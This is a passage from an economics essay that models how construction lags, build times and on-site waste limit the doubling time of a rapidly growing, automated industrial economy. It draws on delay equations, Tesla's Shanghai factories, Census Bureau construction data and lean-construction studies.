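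Keeping industries separate cancels out changes in price, but using dollars instead of tonnes can still cause errors in either direction, because most industries make more than one product. A dollar buys much less aircraft alloy than reinforcing bar, and the two need different plant, but a table that puts them in one sector treats them as interchangeable. A fast-growing economy would buy a different mix of products from today's, so the sector average would be wrong for it.

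The capital data make this worse. Only about 70 industries have their own figure for capital per dollar of output, so the 398 sectors have to share those figures. A maker of machine tools therefore gets the same figure as a maker of farm equipment, although machine tools matter far more here. The tables alone don't show whether this error lengthens or shortens the calculated doubling time. In the US comparison, 45 sectors gave a lower growth rate than 398, which hints that finer data would shorten the doubling time, but this is a single case. Kogelschatz also finds that consumption strongly affects how sensitive the growth rate is to such errors, so a margin of error calculated for full reinvestment would not apply to an economy that consumes part of its output.

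The calculation also leaves out most of the effect of construction time. In the equation, capital starts work as soon as it is made, but a real power station takes years to build. The capital figures include interest for those years at today's rates, which are far too low for an economy that doubles every year. Von Neumann handled such delays by splitting a long process into short steps and counting the unfinished product of each step as a separate good. A half-built power station then counts as a good that the economy has to make and hold, even though it generates no electricity.

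## Put construction time into the growth equation

An industry that is always building new plants has some capital at work and some still under construction. The faster the industry grows, the more capital it has under construction relative to capital at work, because a larger share of its plants were ordered recently.

### The delay equation

Let each unit of working capital yield *a* units of new capital a year, after subtracting wear, and let all of it go into new plant. For now, every unit waits the same time *L* before it starts work. The capital entering service today then comes from the output of *L* years ago. If *K*(*t*) is the stock of working capital at time *t*,

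yearly increase in *K* at time *t* = *a* × *K*(*t* − *L*)

In steady growth at rate *g*, the stock of *L* years ago was exp(−*gL*) times today's, where exp(*x*) means 2.718 raised to the power *x*. The industry therefore adds *a* exp(−*gL*) of its present size each year, and that is its growth rate:

*g* = *a* exp(−*gL*)

To solve the equation, multiply both sides by *L* exp(*gL*), which gives *gL* × exp(*gL*) = *aL*. So *gL* is the number that gives *aL* when multiplied by its own exponential. Mathematicians call the function that finds this number the Lambert W function, and the solution is

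*g* = *W*(*aL*) / *L*

For example, *W*(0.4) is 0.297, because 0.297 × exp(0.297) is 0.4. If *a* is 0.8 and *L* is half a year, *aL* is 0.4 and the growth rate *g* is 0.297/0.5, or 0.59 per year. Mathematical software usually includes the function, but trying values of *g* until the two sides of the equation match works just as well.

With *a* at 0.8 per year, close to Binder's rate for plants running round the clock, the results are:

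| Lag *L* (years) | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) | Unfinished capital per unit of working capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.17 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 1.41 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 1.84 | 1.12 |

The last column gives another way to read the equation. With a two-year lag, the industry has 1.12 units of capital under construction for every working unit, so it owns 2.12 units for each one that produces. Dividing the output of 0.8 by 2.12 gives the growth rate, 0.38. The lag has the same effect as multiplying the capital needed per unit of output by exp(*gL*).

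A two-year lag adds a little less than a year to the doubling time. An extra year of lag never adds more than 0.69 years, and it adds less when the lag is already long, because a delay forgoes less growth in an industry that is growing slowly.

The equation is an old one in economics. Kalecki's *A Macrodynamic Theory of Business Cycles* (1935) introduced a fixed delay between ordering capital goods and installing them, called a gestation lag. Prescott and Kydland's *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1982) later made slow construction a central part of a model of the ups and downs of the post-war US economy. Both works were about business cycles, but *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (Fabbri, Faggian and colleagues, 2025) applies Kalecki's delay to growth. It derives the same equation and interprets the solution as the highest growth rate the economy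 can attain. This rate is also the economy's interest rate, as in von Neumann's model.

Their treatment of wear slightly overstates growth. They subtract wear from *a* before applying the delay, as the table above does, but a machine that breaks today is lost at once and its replacement arrives only after the lag. If capital yields 0.9 a year before wear, a tenth of it wears out each year, and the lag is one year, then correcting this lengthens the doubling time from 17 months to 18.

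An industry does not reach its steady growth rate immediately. Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous growth and time-to-build*, proves that an economy of this kind has a single steady growth path and approaches it through oscillations. If an industry with *a* = 1 and a one-year construction lag starts reinvesting today with nothing under construction, it doesn't grow in the first year. It doubles in the second, because a full year of output comes into service, then grows by 75% in the third and 76% in the fourth, which is almost exactly the steady rate. The initial delay matters more than the oscillations, since no industry can expand before its first new plants open.

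### When to shorten payback and when to shorten the lag

Payback time and lag both affect the doubling time, but rarely equally. This table shows how the doubling time changes when one of them halves and the other stays the same.

| Payback time | Lag | Doubling time | With payback halved | With lag halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 3 months | 12.3 months | 7.0 months | 11.4 months |
| 15 months | 24 months | 22.1 months | 15.4 months | 17.0 months |
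| 1.2 months | 12 months | 4.8 months | 3.8 months | 3.1 months |

In the first row, the lag is short, so the growth rate is close to *a* and faster construction saves less than a month. In the last row, plants pay for themselves in five weeks but new ones take a year to open, so faster construction is the better investment.

The exact rule for small changes is that a 1% rise in *a* increases the growth rate by 1/(1 + *gL*) percent, and a 1% cut in the lag increases it by *gL*/(1 + *gL*) percent. The two changes are equally valuable when *gL* is 1, which happens when payback time is about 37% of the lag. With a payback time of 15 months, the average lag would have to exceed 41 months before shortening it helped more. If spending is spread evenly over construction, a 41-month lag means a plant takes almost seven years to build. Payback is therefore the more important limit for an economy using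 present methods, though the lag also matters.

As production improves and the payback time falls well below the lag, the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of *a*, so large gains in productivity have small effects. With a one-year lag, raising *a* from 10 to 100 per year cuts the doubling time from 4.8 months to 2.5. Halving both the payback time and the lag always halves the doubling time, so anyone who predicts a doubling in weeks must assume large improvements in both.

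### Doubling faster than plants can be built

An industry in steady growth can double in less time than it takes to build a plant, as the earlier example of plants with a three-month payback showed. Build time sets a minimum only for the first doubling of an industry that starts with nothing under construction.

In the last row of the table, where *a* is 10 and the lag is a year, the industry doubles every 4.8 months even though each plant takes a full year to build. The plants opening this month were ordered a year ago, when the industry was about a sixth of its present size. For every 100 working plants, about 470 more are under construction.

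If the doubling time equals the lag *L*, the stock has doubled since the capital now entering service was ordered, so exp(*gL*) = 2 and *gL* = ln 2, or about 0.693. Multiplying *gL* by exp(*gL*) gives *aL* = 0.693 × 2, or about 1.39. The industry doubles in less time than the lag whenever *aL* is larger than that, which means that payback takes less than 72% of the lag.

Today's data don't support a payback anywhere near five weeks for a whole economy. Binder's fastest case, which assumes no downtime and free labour, has a growth rate of 1.38 per year before lags, or a payback of about nine months. At that rate, the economy's doubling time would be shorter than the average lag only if that lag were longer than a year.

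### Why the lag is about half the build time

So far, the lag has been the same for every unit of capital. On a real site the lags differ, and using a single lag of half the build time, *T*, replaces them with their average. This approximation is good at moderate growth rates but too optimistic at high ones.

With even spending, there is an exact answer, and it is simpler than the approximation. The projects under construction today are those that will open during the next *T* years, and each of them takes 1/*T* of its cost per year. Total spending is therefore the coming increase in working capital divided by *T*, a relationship that also appears in *Kalecki's Distribution Cycle*, an account of Kalecki's model. If industry spends all its output *aK* in this way, then

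*aK*(*t*) = [*K*(*t* + *T*) − *K*(*t*)] / *T*

and so *K*(*t* + *T*) is (1 + *aT*) times *K*(*t*). Working capital grows by the factor 1 + *aT* in every build time, which gives a growth rate of

*g* = ln(1 + *aT*) / *T*

where ln is the natural logarithm. If payback time equals build time, *aT* is 1 and the industry doubles in exactly one build time. So the plant that took a year to build and a year to pay back would double its industry in 12 months, slightly longer than the 11.8 months that the half-of-build-time rule gave. If payback is shorter than the build time, the industry doubles before a plant started today can open.

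The rule errs because growth compounds. In an industry growing at 0.8 per year, a unit of capital committed two years before opening could otherwise have grown to 4.95 units, so that is its real cost. One committed a year before opening costs 2.23, and one installed on the last day costs 1. Under the rule, all the capital in a two-year project would cost 2.23, the figure for the midpoint. The true average is

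[exp(*gT*) − 1] / (*gT*)

which comes to 2.47, or 11% more. The early capital costs so much more than the midpoint figure that the late capital cannot make up for it. To grow at 0.8 per year with two-year builds, an industry would therefore need *a* to be 1.98, and the rule would put the requirement at 1.78.

For slower industries the error hardly matters. If *a* is 0.8 and plants take two years to build, the exact doubling time is 17.4 months and the rule gives 17.0. If *a* is 10, the exact figure is 5.5 months and the rule gives 4.8.

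The assumption of even spending can matter more than this. Fernández Casillas and Ruiz Andújar show in *Time-to-build, growth and welfare* that steady growth depends on how a project's financing is spread over time. With *a* = 0.8 and two-year builds, spending three-quarters of the money in the first year lengthens the doubling time to 18.6 months, while spending three-quarters in the second shortens it to 16.0 months. A builder can therefore speed up growth by having the expensive machines arrive as late as the schedule allows, even if the plant is finished no sooner.

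Commissioning has the opposite effect, lengthening the average lag, because nearly all the capital is already in place when it begins. If a two-year project consists of eighteen months of even spending and six months of testing, the average lag is fifteen months, not the twelve given by the half-of-build-time rule. The rule therefore tends to understate the lag for plants that need long tuning before they work properly.

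### Smoother delays

Some models spread waiting times out much more widely. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review from the research institute Epoch AI, test whether slow investment would undermine their case for very fast growth. In their model, actual investment moves gradually towards the amount that people are currently saving. The rate of adjustment is *η* per year, and 1/*η* is the average delay. Solving the model for steady growth gives

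*g* = (*η*/2) × [√(1 + 4*As*/*η*) − 1]

where *A* is output per unit of capital and *s* is the share of output saved. With full saving, *As* is the same as *a* here.

If the average delay equals the payback time, growth falls to 0.618 of its no-delay rate under Erdil and Besiroglu's gradual adjustment and to 0.567 under a fixed lag. The results differ because gradual adjustment multiplies the required capital by 1 + *gL*, while a fixed lag multiplies it by exp(*gL*). These factors are nearly the same for short delays but differ greatly for long ones. With *a* at 10 and an average delay of a year, the doubling time is 3.1 months under gradual adjustment and 4.8 months under a fixed lag.

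The smoother model gives faster growth because some of its capital starts work almost immediately. When the average delay is a year, 22% of investment is in place within three months and soon producing more capital. This may be reasonable for an economy that buys trucks and servers as well as refineries, but it describes a refinery poorly, because a refinery produces nothing three months after construction starts. A fixed lag or evenly spread spending is the safer assumption for a minimum doubling time that depends on building whole plants.

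Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the effect of delays "can be safely ignored" compared with the uncertainty in *A* and *s*, and that delays matter substantially only if they are much longer than 18 months. Their formula gives a larger effect. They put *A* at two-thirds per year, so with full reinvestment and no delay the economy would double in 12.5 months. An 18-month delay lengthens this to 20 months, and a three-year delay, which is within the "few years" they consider most likely, lengthens it to 25 months.

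Their conclusion does suit their question of whether growth could be about ten times faster than it is now. Even with the three-year delay, full reinvestment gives a growth rate of 0.33 per year. But a factor of two is the whole difference between estimates of one year and two years for the doubling time with present methods, so an estimate of that time must include delays.

### Lags in the full US calculation

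*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* adds lags to the calculation with hundreds of industries. Binder guesses a growth rate *g*, multiplies each capital requirement by exp(*gL*), where *L* is the lag for that kind of capital, then solves for the growth rate again, repeating until the guess and the answer agree. He uses only two lags, one for structures and one for all other capital, here called equipment. The table gives annual growth rates, with doubling times in brackets. The rates assume that plants run round the clock with normal downtime, and they have robots and computing priced in.

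| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 0.25 years | 0.5 years | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 (11 months) | 0.73 (11 months) | 0.68 (12 months) | 0.60 (14 months) | 0.49 (17 months) |
| 0.1 years | 0.75 (11 months) | 0.70 (12 months) | 0.66 (13 months) | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.48 (17 months) |
| 0.25 years | 0.70 (12 months) | 0.66 (13 months) | 0.63 (13 months) | 0.57 (15 months) | 0.47 (18 months) |
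| 0.5 years | 0.64 (13 months) | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.58 (14 months) | 0.54 (15 months) | 0.46 (18 months) |

When both lags are half a year, the larger model gives a growth rate of 0.58. The single equation gives 0.59 for the same starting rate and lag, so it approximates the larger model well when all capital has about the same lag.

The single equation is less suitable when structures and equipment have different lags. A two-year lag on structures alone leaves a growth rate of 0.49, but a two-year lag on everything would cut it to 0.37. Binder attributes the near symmetry of the table to the roughly equal weight of structures and equipment in the fastest-growing economy. Equipment seems to have somewhat more weight, since a half-year lag on equipment alone reduces growth to 0.64, compared with 0.68 for the same lag on structures alone. A week's delay in delivering and installing machines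 therefore slows growth at least as much as a week's delay on buildings, although buildings usually take longer.

A long lag for one type of capital also reduces the effect of a lag for the other. Adding half a year to the equipment lag lowers growth by 0.15 if structures have no lag, but by only 0.03 if they already have a two-year lag. Speeding up equipment deliveries would therefore bring little benefit until buildings also go up faster.

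The US capital figures already include some interest for construction time, so applying the full lag counts part of the delay twice. Binder does not correct for this because the effect is small, but the double counting makes the rates in the table slightly too low.

For the main estimate, *Part 1* assumes average lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures, and doubles the costs of mining and fossil fuels. The effect of these lags depends on how intensively the plants run.

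| How plants run | Growth rate without lags | With lags | Reduction | Doubling time with lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.51 | 0.45 | 12% | 18 months |
| At full capacity on existing shifts | 0.64 | 0.55 | 14% | 15 months |
| Around the clock, with normal downtime | 0.70 | 0.59 | 16% | 14 months |
| All 168 hours a week, no downtime | 1.20 | 0.95 | 21% | 9 months |

The lags are the same in every row, but they reduce growth by almost twice as large a share in the fastest economy as in the slowest. As growth gets faster, lag begins to replace payback as the main limit.

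Under the half-of-build-time rule, a six-month lag for structures implies that they take about a year to build. That is more cautious than another passage in *Part 1*, which suggests that robot crews working day and night could finish in three to six months, for a lag of two to three months at most. But ordinary firms have been slower. Fabbri and colleagues cite data from Koeva (2000) in which companies took about two years on average to install a facility, which would make the structure lag one year. If equipment arrived after about a month, the growth rate in Binder's two-lag table would then be 0.59 instead of the 0.66 for one-year builds, and the economy would double in 14 months instead of 13.

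## Measure how long plants take to build

The lag in the growth equation begins when an industry commits capital to a plant and ends when the plant produces regularly. Few published build times cover exactly that period. Some start at a press release, others at a permit or the start of excavation, and many end before the plant has made anything. These choices can change the measured build time of a single factory by a factor of two.

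### Tesla's 168 days

*The AI Industrial Explosion* puts current best practice for building a large industrial plant at about six months, on the grounds that Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. The figure comes from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which counted working days. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time*, the 168 working days ran from the permits to the arrival of grid electricity. The magazine equates them with about six months, which fits a six-day working week. With five-day weeks, they would be almost eight months.

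The power line opened in October 2019, nine months after Tesla broke ground. By then the stamping, paint and assembly shops were in place and the building work was nearly finished, according to The Drive's *Tesla Q3 Results*. A second building, for battery cells and modules, was not yet in use. Tesla told investors in its *TSLA Update Letter 2019 3Q* (2019) that it was making complete cars on a trial basis. It still had to finalize its manufacturing licence and meet other official requirements before it could raise output or deliver cars, according to the letter as quoted by Electrek (2019). Tesla received the licence in November, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Secures Manufacturing License for Gigafactory 3* (2019).

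Tesla counted ten months from an empty lot to a complete car, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same figure. Regular output took longer. The factory officially opened in December, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expected it to make 1,000 cars a week by the end of the year. That rate is about a third of the plant's capacity, which PMI's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020) puts at 150,000 cars a year. A build time of about a year is therefore better for the growth equation than 168 days.

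### Where to start and stop counting

Ideally, build time would be measured from the date of first spending, but companies rarely publish it. Ground-breaking is usually the best substitute, because heavy spending follows soon after. Announcements and permit applications come too early, because planning takes engineers' time but hardly any steel or machinery, and so uses almost none of industry's output.

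The measured build time of Tesla's second Shanghai plant, which assembles large batteries for power grids, depends a good deal on the starting date. Tesla was already using a local scheme for faster approvals in December 2023 (Shanghai Municipal Government, *New Tesla Shanghai energy storage factory gets go-ahead*, 2024). It broke ground on 23 May 2024 and was due to complete construction by the end of that year (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Tesla's energy storage plant in Lin-gang nearing completion*, 2024). Production of the first battery began on 11 February 2025 (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production*, 2025). The plant therefore took about 14 months to reach production from the approvals work, but less than nine from ground-breaking, and construction alone was due to take about seven.

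For the growth equation, the construction time should usually end between a plant's first product and its full output. Builders call a plant *mechanically complete* when all the equipment is in place but production has not begun, which is too early because the plant must still be commissioned. The first product is usually too early as well, since a new plant may make very little for months. Full output is slightly too late, because the plant already contributes while its output is rising. If output climbs evenly from zero to its full level over six months, the plant makes as much in that time as one that opened at full output halfway through, so the count should stop three months after the first product.

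Extending an existing site is faster than building a new one. Tesla completed the main building for a second car model in Shanghai less than five months after launching the expansion, according to PMI. Part of that speed came from roads, power lines and suppliers already in place from the first phase. An industry could double once by extending its existing sites, but after several doublings it would need new ones, so the time to build a new site is the safer figure for sustained growth.

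Average construction time should also be weighted by project cost, because the growth equation is about capital. The Census Bureau's *Average Number of Months from Start to Completion for Private Nonresidential Construction* gives 11.3 months for US manufacturing projects completed in 2024 and 2025, but this average counts a $200,000 project as much as a $200 million one. Projects costing $100 million or more took an average of 27.7 months.

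### Time in a supplier's queue

Equipment lead times include both the time to build a machine and the time an order waits in the queue. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print the circuits on advanced chips. A buyer waits 12 to 18 months for one, according to the forum post *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, but assembly takes only four to five months. Installing it in the chip factory brings the total to seven to nine months. Much of the rest of the wait is time in the queue, although some of it goes into making components such as precision optics.

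The growth equation should include the time needed to make and install a machine, but not the time its order spends in the queue, because a machine that nobody has started to make ties up no capital. In steady growth, ASML would expand as fast as its customers, and they could order early enough for each machine to arrive when its building was ready.

In a real expansion, however, orders can rise faster than suppliers can grow. The same post puts ASML's capacity at about 65 of its most advanced machines a year. If customers ordered 130 a year and capacity stayed the same, the backlog would grow by 65 machines a year, adding a year to the wait each year. Zarnowitz (1973), in *Indicators and Stages of Investment in Plant and Equipment*, expected that late in ordinary booms, makers of capital goods would be short of capacity, unfilled orders would pile up, and deliveries would take longer. A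 forecast that starts from today's capital stock should therefore include queues, even though they do not limit steady growth.

### What surveys have found

Much of the survey evidence includes planning time as well as construction time. Mayer (1960), in *Plant and Equipment Lead Times*, surveyed companies about new industrial plants and additions to existing ones. According to Millar, Oliner and Sichel (2012), in *Time-to-Plan Lags for Commercial Construction Projects*, the average total was 22 months, with 7 for planning and 15 for construction. Only the 15 months of construction belong in the growth equation, plus any commissioning that came afterward.

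*The Facts About Time-To-Build* (Koeva Brooks, 2000) draws on newspaper and trade-journal reports about plants built by listed companies. In most industries, the plants took about two years on average to build, and the one-year lag for structures came from this figure. However, as Millar and colleagues point out, the count starts when a company announces that it intends to build, so it includes some planning. If the planning took as long as in Mayer's survey, construction would have lasted about 17 months and the lag would be closer to nine months than to a year.

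Older studies that Millar and colleagues summarize are broadly consistent with this. Krainer put the time from board approval to completion at two to three years. Montgomery found that US nonresidential buildings took an average of 17 months to construct between 1961 and 1991. In Millar and colleagues' own data, which cover more than 80,000 offices, shops, hotels and warehouses, planning alone took an average of 17 months, or more than 28 months when projects are weighted by cost.

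Data from India cover public and private projects in an unusually wide range of industries. Fernandes and Rigato (2025), in *K Wasn't Built in a Day*, measured the time from announcement to completion for 42,691 projects, from steel plants to irrigation canals. The median was 2.5 years and the mean about 3.5, because a minority of projects took a decade or more. Factories were among the faster kinds, while energy and mining projects took longer. These figures are probably too low because they include only completed projects. A plant announced in 2020, for example, is in the sample only if it was finished by March 2022, when the data end.

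These studies disagree about whether larger projects take longer. Koeva Brooks found that lead times generally did not depend on project size. In India, a project that cost 1% more took 0.18% longer, which implies that one costing ten times as much takes about one and a half times as long. The Census Bureau figures fit the Indian result better. US factories costing $10 million to $100 million took 18.4 months, and those costing more took 1.5 times as long. Plants that make the news tend to be large, so Koeva Brooks's newspaper sample may have contained too narrow a range of sizes to show the effect.

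US build times have changed little in recent years. Manufacturing projects of all sizes took an average of 11.0 months in the Census Bureau's table for 2018 and 2019, and 11.3 months in its latest table. The bureau's method is more reliable than press reports. Owners in a sample of projects report the work done every month from start to completion, as the bureau explains in *Construction Length of Total Time Statistics Methodology*. Completion means the end of construction, so commissioning may still follow.

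### Build times by kind of plant

The estimates for data centers, chip factories and power plants in the table below come from Epoch AI, which examined how lead times could slow the growth of computing for AI.

| Plant | Typical time | Fastest case | Start and end points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car factory | 1–2 years (most factories, *The AI Industrial Explosion*) | 10 months (Tesla, Shanghai, 2019) | Fastest: ground-breaking to first trial car |
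| Battery assembly plant | 1–2 years (same estimate) | 9 months (Tesla, Shanghai, 2024–25) | Fastest: ground-breaking to first product |
| Extension of a car factory | – | Under 5 months (Tesla, Shanghai, 2019–20) | Launch of the project to completion of the main building |
| Factory costing $10–100 million | 18 months (US, 2024–25, Census Bureau) | – | Start to completion of construction |
| Factory costing $100 million or more, including steelworks and chemical plants | 28 months (US, 2024–25, Census Bureau) | – | Start to completion of construction |
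| Data center | 1–2 years (Epoch AI) | 122 days (xAI's Colossus, 2024) | Loosely defined: start of the project to operation |
| Chip factory | 2.5 years (US, 2010–20, Epoch AI) | – | Construction only; a new cutting-edge plant takes 4–5 years with permits and other preparation |
| Power plant, 100–1,000 megawatts | 2–6 years (US, Epoch AI) | 2 years | Construction |

The estimate of one to two years for most factories looks optimistic for the largest ones, given the Census average of 28 months. The Census Bureau groups steelworks and chemical plants with other manufacturing, so they have no separate average. Its construction categories exclude mines, so a calculation for the whole economy needs another source for them.

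Construction times for power plants vary widely, and coal plants can fall near the upper end of the range. Industrial Info, a firm that tracks industrial projects, reported that construction of the Elm Road coal plant in Wisconsin began in June 2005 and would not finish until late 2009. Epoch AI notes that the lead time for a chip factory could end anywhere between the first chip, when most chips may still be faulty, and production at full capacity. People also disagree about how much of a chip factory's long construction time is unavoidable.

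### Why record builds can mislead

The more plants an industry builds, the shorter its record build time gets, even if nobody gets any better at building. Consider 1,000 similar plants with a median build time of 24 months, where two-thirds take between 16 and 36 months. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve with a long tail of slow projects, the fastest plant will take about seven months. With only ten plants, the fastest would take about 13 months.

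SynMax's *Data center construction trends 2025–2027* tracked 138 data center projects from land clearing to completion. Meta built the fastest one, yet its 11 projects took longer on average than the industry's. SynMax concludes that speed depends mainly on the construction method, not the company. But it treats Meta's fastest building type as an outlier, because these buildings have a specialized use and carry more operational risk.

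A record build time may also cover less work than it seems to. xAI installed Colossus in a disused factory, so the 122 days did not include putting up the main building. Tesla had unusual help in Shanghai, where it got land, permits and loans from state-owned banks very quickly. An analyst quoted by Bloomberg Businessweek called the pace "quite fast, even by Chinese standards".

A record construction time is good evidence of what is physically possible. Tesla built a working car factory in about a year, so a similar plant does not have to take two. But the minimum doubling time depends on whether every plant can be built that fast at once. One favoured project can have the best crews and go first in every supplier's queue, but not every project in an industry can.

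Building faster can also cost more. Fernandes and Rigato cite the Pentagon, which builders rushed to finish during the Second World War with workers on site around the clock. Its cost rose 80%, from a planned $35 million to $63 million. An industry with a payback time of 15 months and a lag of one year doubles in 17 months. If hurrying cut the lag to six months but made all new capital 80% more expensive, the payback time would be 27 months and the doubling time would rise to more than 22 months. Halving the lag would speed up growth only if it added less than about 28% to costs. Some of the extra cost of hurrying today is overtime pay, which robots would not need, so the trade-off should be better under full automation.

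Average construction times, by contrast, probably overstate how long the same builders would take in an industry that doubled every year, because most owners today have little reason to hurry. Fernandes and Rigato studied a credit squeeze that followed audits of Indian banks in 2015. Firms that depended on the more affected banks started fewer projects but finished existing ones sooner, because the squeeze made early income more valuable to them. Each standard deviation of exposure to the squeeze made an unfinished project 6% more likely to be completed in any given period. Owners in an industry that doubled every year would have a much stronger reason to hurry.

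The average construction time for large plants is therefore the right figure for estimating growth with present building practice. A record time can show how much faster one plant could be built, if it is reported with the cost and a list of what was finished.

### From build time to lag

The half-of-build-time rule assumes that spending is spread evenly over the build. The Census Bureau also publishes the share of construction work done in each month, which can be used to check this assumption. On US projects costing $100 million or more, spending starts slowly, peaks about nine to twelve months in, then declines. The average dollar is spent about 14 months into a 28-month build on these projects, and about nine months into a 19-month build on projects costing $10 million to $100 million. The rule therefore works well for construction, but commissioning time still has to be added in full.

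Three plants from the table show how much the conversion can vary. The last column gives the doubling time for an industry with a 15-month payback time if all its capital waited as long as that plant's did.

| Plant | Build time | Construction lag | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's battery assembly plant | 9 months | 5 months | 13 months |
| US factory costing $100 million or more | 31 months | 17 months | 19 months |
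| Data center | 18 months | 4.5 months | 13 months |

For the battery plant, half of the seven-month construction period is about three and a half months. Adding the six weeks between the end of construction and the first product gives a lag of five months. This is slightly too short, because the plant did not reach full output on its first day.

The large factory takes 28 months to build, so its average lag up to completion is 14 months. The table assumes three months for commissioning, which the Census Bureau does not measure. Machines that arrive late in the project would reduce the average lag.

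The data center has the shortest lag, although it takes twice as long to build as the battery plant. At the prices used in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, servers make up about two-thirds of its cost, and they can arrive near the end of construction. If they arrive two months before the data center opens and the other spending is spread evenly over 18 months, the average lag is four and a half months, compared with the nine months estimated by taking half the build time.

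Binder's main estimate assumes a six-month lag for structures, but the Census figures imply 14 months for large American factories, not counting commissioning. If structures take 14 months and equipment takes about one month, Binder's two-lag table implies a doubling time of about 15 months when plants run round the clock, compared with 13 months for a six-month structure lag.

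## Separate working time from waiting and rework

A large American factory takes 28 months to build on average, but builders don't work on every part of it the whole time. Crews wait for steel, rooms stand empty between trades, and workers redo faulty work. Removing this lost time would let plants open sooner without anyone working faster, though how much sooner depends on whether the lost time was holding up the project.

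### What counts as useful work

The usual way of sorting construction time comes from lean production, a management method developed in Toyota's car factories. Koskela (1992) applied it to building in *Application of the New Production Philosophy to Construction*. His framework divides production into conversions, which turn materials into part of the product, and flows, which are what happens to the materials between conversions, such as inspection, waiting and moving. *Lean production in construction* explains that every activity takes time and costs money, but only conversions add value.

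The Construction Industry Institute's *Application of Lean Manufacturing Principles to Construction* separates activities that add no value but are still required from those that are pure waste. For a steel roof beam, bolting it into the frame adds value. Trucking it to the site, lifting it with a crane and checking the bolts add no value but are required. Leaving it in the yard for three weeks is waste, and so is moving it twice because it was stored where a trench has to be dug.

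One can find the waiting time in a schedule by following a steel beam from the mill to the roof, recording when anything happens to it and the reason for each wait. One can then check whether the project would have finished earlier without that wait. The institute traced structural steel and process piping in roughly this way and found a lot of waste. Most research has followed workers instead, because labour costs strongly affect a builder's profit.

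### How workers spend their time

The best-known figure comes from Horman and Kenley (2005). In *Quantifying Levels of Wasted Time in Construction with Meta-Analysis*, they combined 26 studies from the previous 30 years and found that wasteful activity took up an average of 49.6% of construction time, with wide variation.

Many such studies use work sampling, in which an observer records what each worker is doing at set or random times. If workers are installing something in 40 of 100 observations, the share of direct work is 40%. In *What a Waste of Time*, Wandahl, Neve and Lerche (2021) collected 474 measurements of this share and found an average of 43.6%, though single results ranged from under 10% to over 90%. They give averages by trade but not for industrial sites specifically. Among trades that a factory needs, the average was 41% for steelwork, 47% for electrical work and 32% for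 heating and ventilation, but the differences between trades were not statistically significant. They attribute much of the uncertainty to studies that define direct work and waste differently.

A Finnish study shows how much the definition matters. For *Unlocking Productivity* (2024), Görsch, Seppänen and colleagues put cameras on the helmets of 14 electricians, plumbers and ventilation installers at four building projects and analysed 156 hours of footage. The table groups the workers' activities.

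| Activity | Share of working time |
|---|---|
| Installing (direct work) | 18.9% |
| Preparing work and handling materials on the spot | 31.1% |
| Measuring, inspecting, cleaning and fetching things from nearby | 14.1% |
| Talking | 10.3% |
| Waiting and other activities unrelated to work | 10.1% |
| Searching, walking and fetching things from more than 30 metres away | 13.4% |
| Rework | 2.0% |

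The waste share is 81% if everything except installing counts as waste, about 26% if only the last three rows count, and 36% if talk is added to those rows. The recordings had no sound, so nobody could separate discussion of the plans from unrelated conversation.

Nearly three-quarters of the interruptions that Görsch and colleagues filmed contained no waste, because the worker was getting ready for the next piece of installation. These interruptions lasted about a minute and a half on average. They are evidence against the assumption, in the same researchers' review of earlier work, that all time outside direct work is waste. The review uses that assumption to convert direct-work shares of 30–60% into waste of 40–70%.

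Kalsaas, in *Work-Time Waste in Construction*, suspected that some published figures were exaggerated for political purposes. He measured waste of 5% with one method and 17% with a more detailed one. Half is therefore a reasonable estimate of the time workers spend on something other than installing, but much too high an estimate of the time that could be eliminated.

### Why work stops

Görsch and colleagues also recorded what was missing when work went badly. Parts and materials accounted for 36% of the 1,320 cases, tools and machinery for 20%, unfinished work by an earlier trade for 19%, and drawings and specifications for only 3%. Late drawings probably matter more than that, because a contractor without drawings may not send a crew at all, and helmet cameras record only crews that are on site.

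The projects with particular problems fit this explanation. On an apartment project with design problems in its prefabricated bathrooms, 19% of the electricians' interruptions were long, compared with 3–8% on the other three projects. In a shopping mall with distant storage areas, 22% of the plumbers' interruptions were long, compared with 1–6% elsewhere. Long interruptions averaged 20 minutes and made up 7% of all interruptions but a third of total interruption time.

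Rework took up only 2% of the workers' time in this study, but a repair can delay construction for much longer than it takes to do. A misplaced anchor bolt might take an hour to move but hold up a steel column for a week, until the right crew comes back. Other measurements of rework are hard to compare because, as *Waste in Construction* notes, the literature does not make clear whether rework comes only from defects or also from change orders and unfinished tasks. The distinction matters for an industry that copies its own plants, because reusing a finished design could avoid most changes but would not stop crews from misplacing bolts.

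Inspections can also cause delays much longer than the inspections themselves. The Finnish installers spent 3% of their time inspecting. If an electrician finishes a wall on Monday and the inspector comes on Thursday, the plasterers wait three days for an inspection that may take ten minutes.

Planning records also show these interruptions. In the late 1980s, Gregory Howell and Glenn Ballard began comparing what builders planned for each week with what they finished. On a typical US project, crews completed only about half of the week's assignments, according to Building Design+Construction's *Lean construction boosts productivity*. The Last Planner system, which came out of this work, is meant to raise that share by assigning a task only when its materials, drawings and workspace are ready.

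A crew can miss half its assignments without losing half the week, because a task due on Friday and finished on Monday counts as a miss, and the crew may have done other useful work in the meantime. Missed assignments are better evidence of unreliable plans, which make it hard for the next crew to know when to come. Görsch and colleagues point out that even sites that use Last Planner often miss their targets, partly because planners check for obstacles only informally.

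### When removing idle time shortens a build

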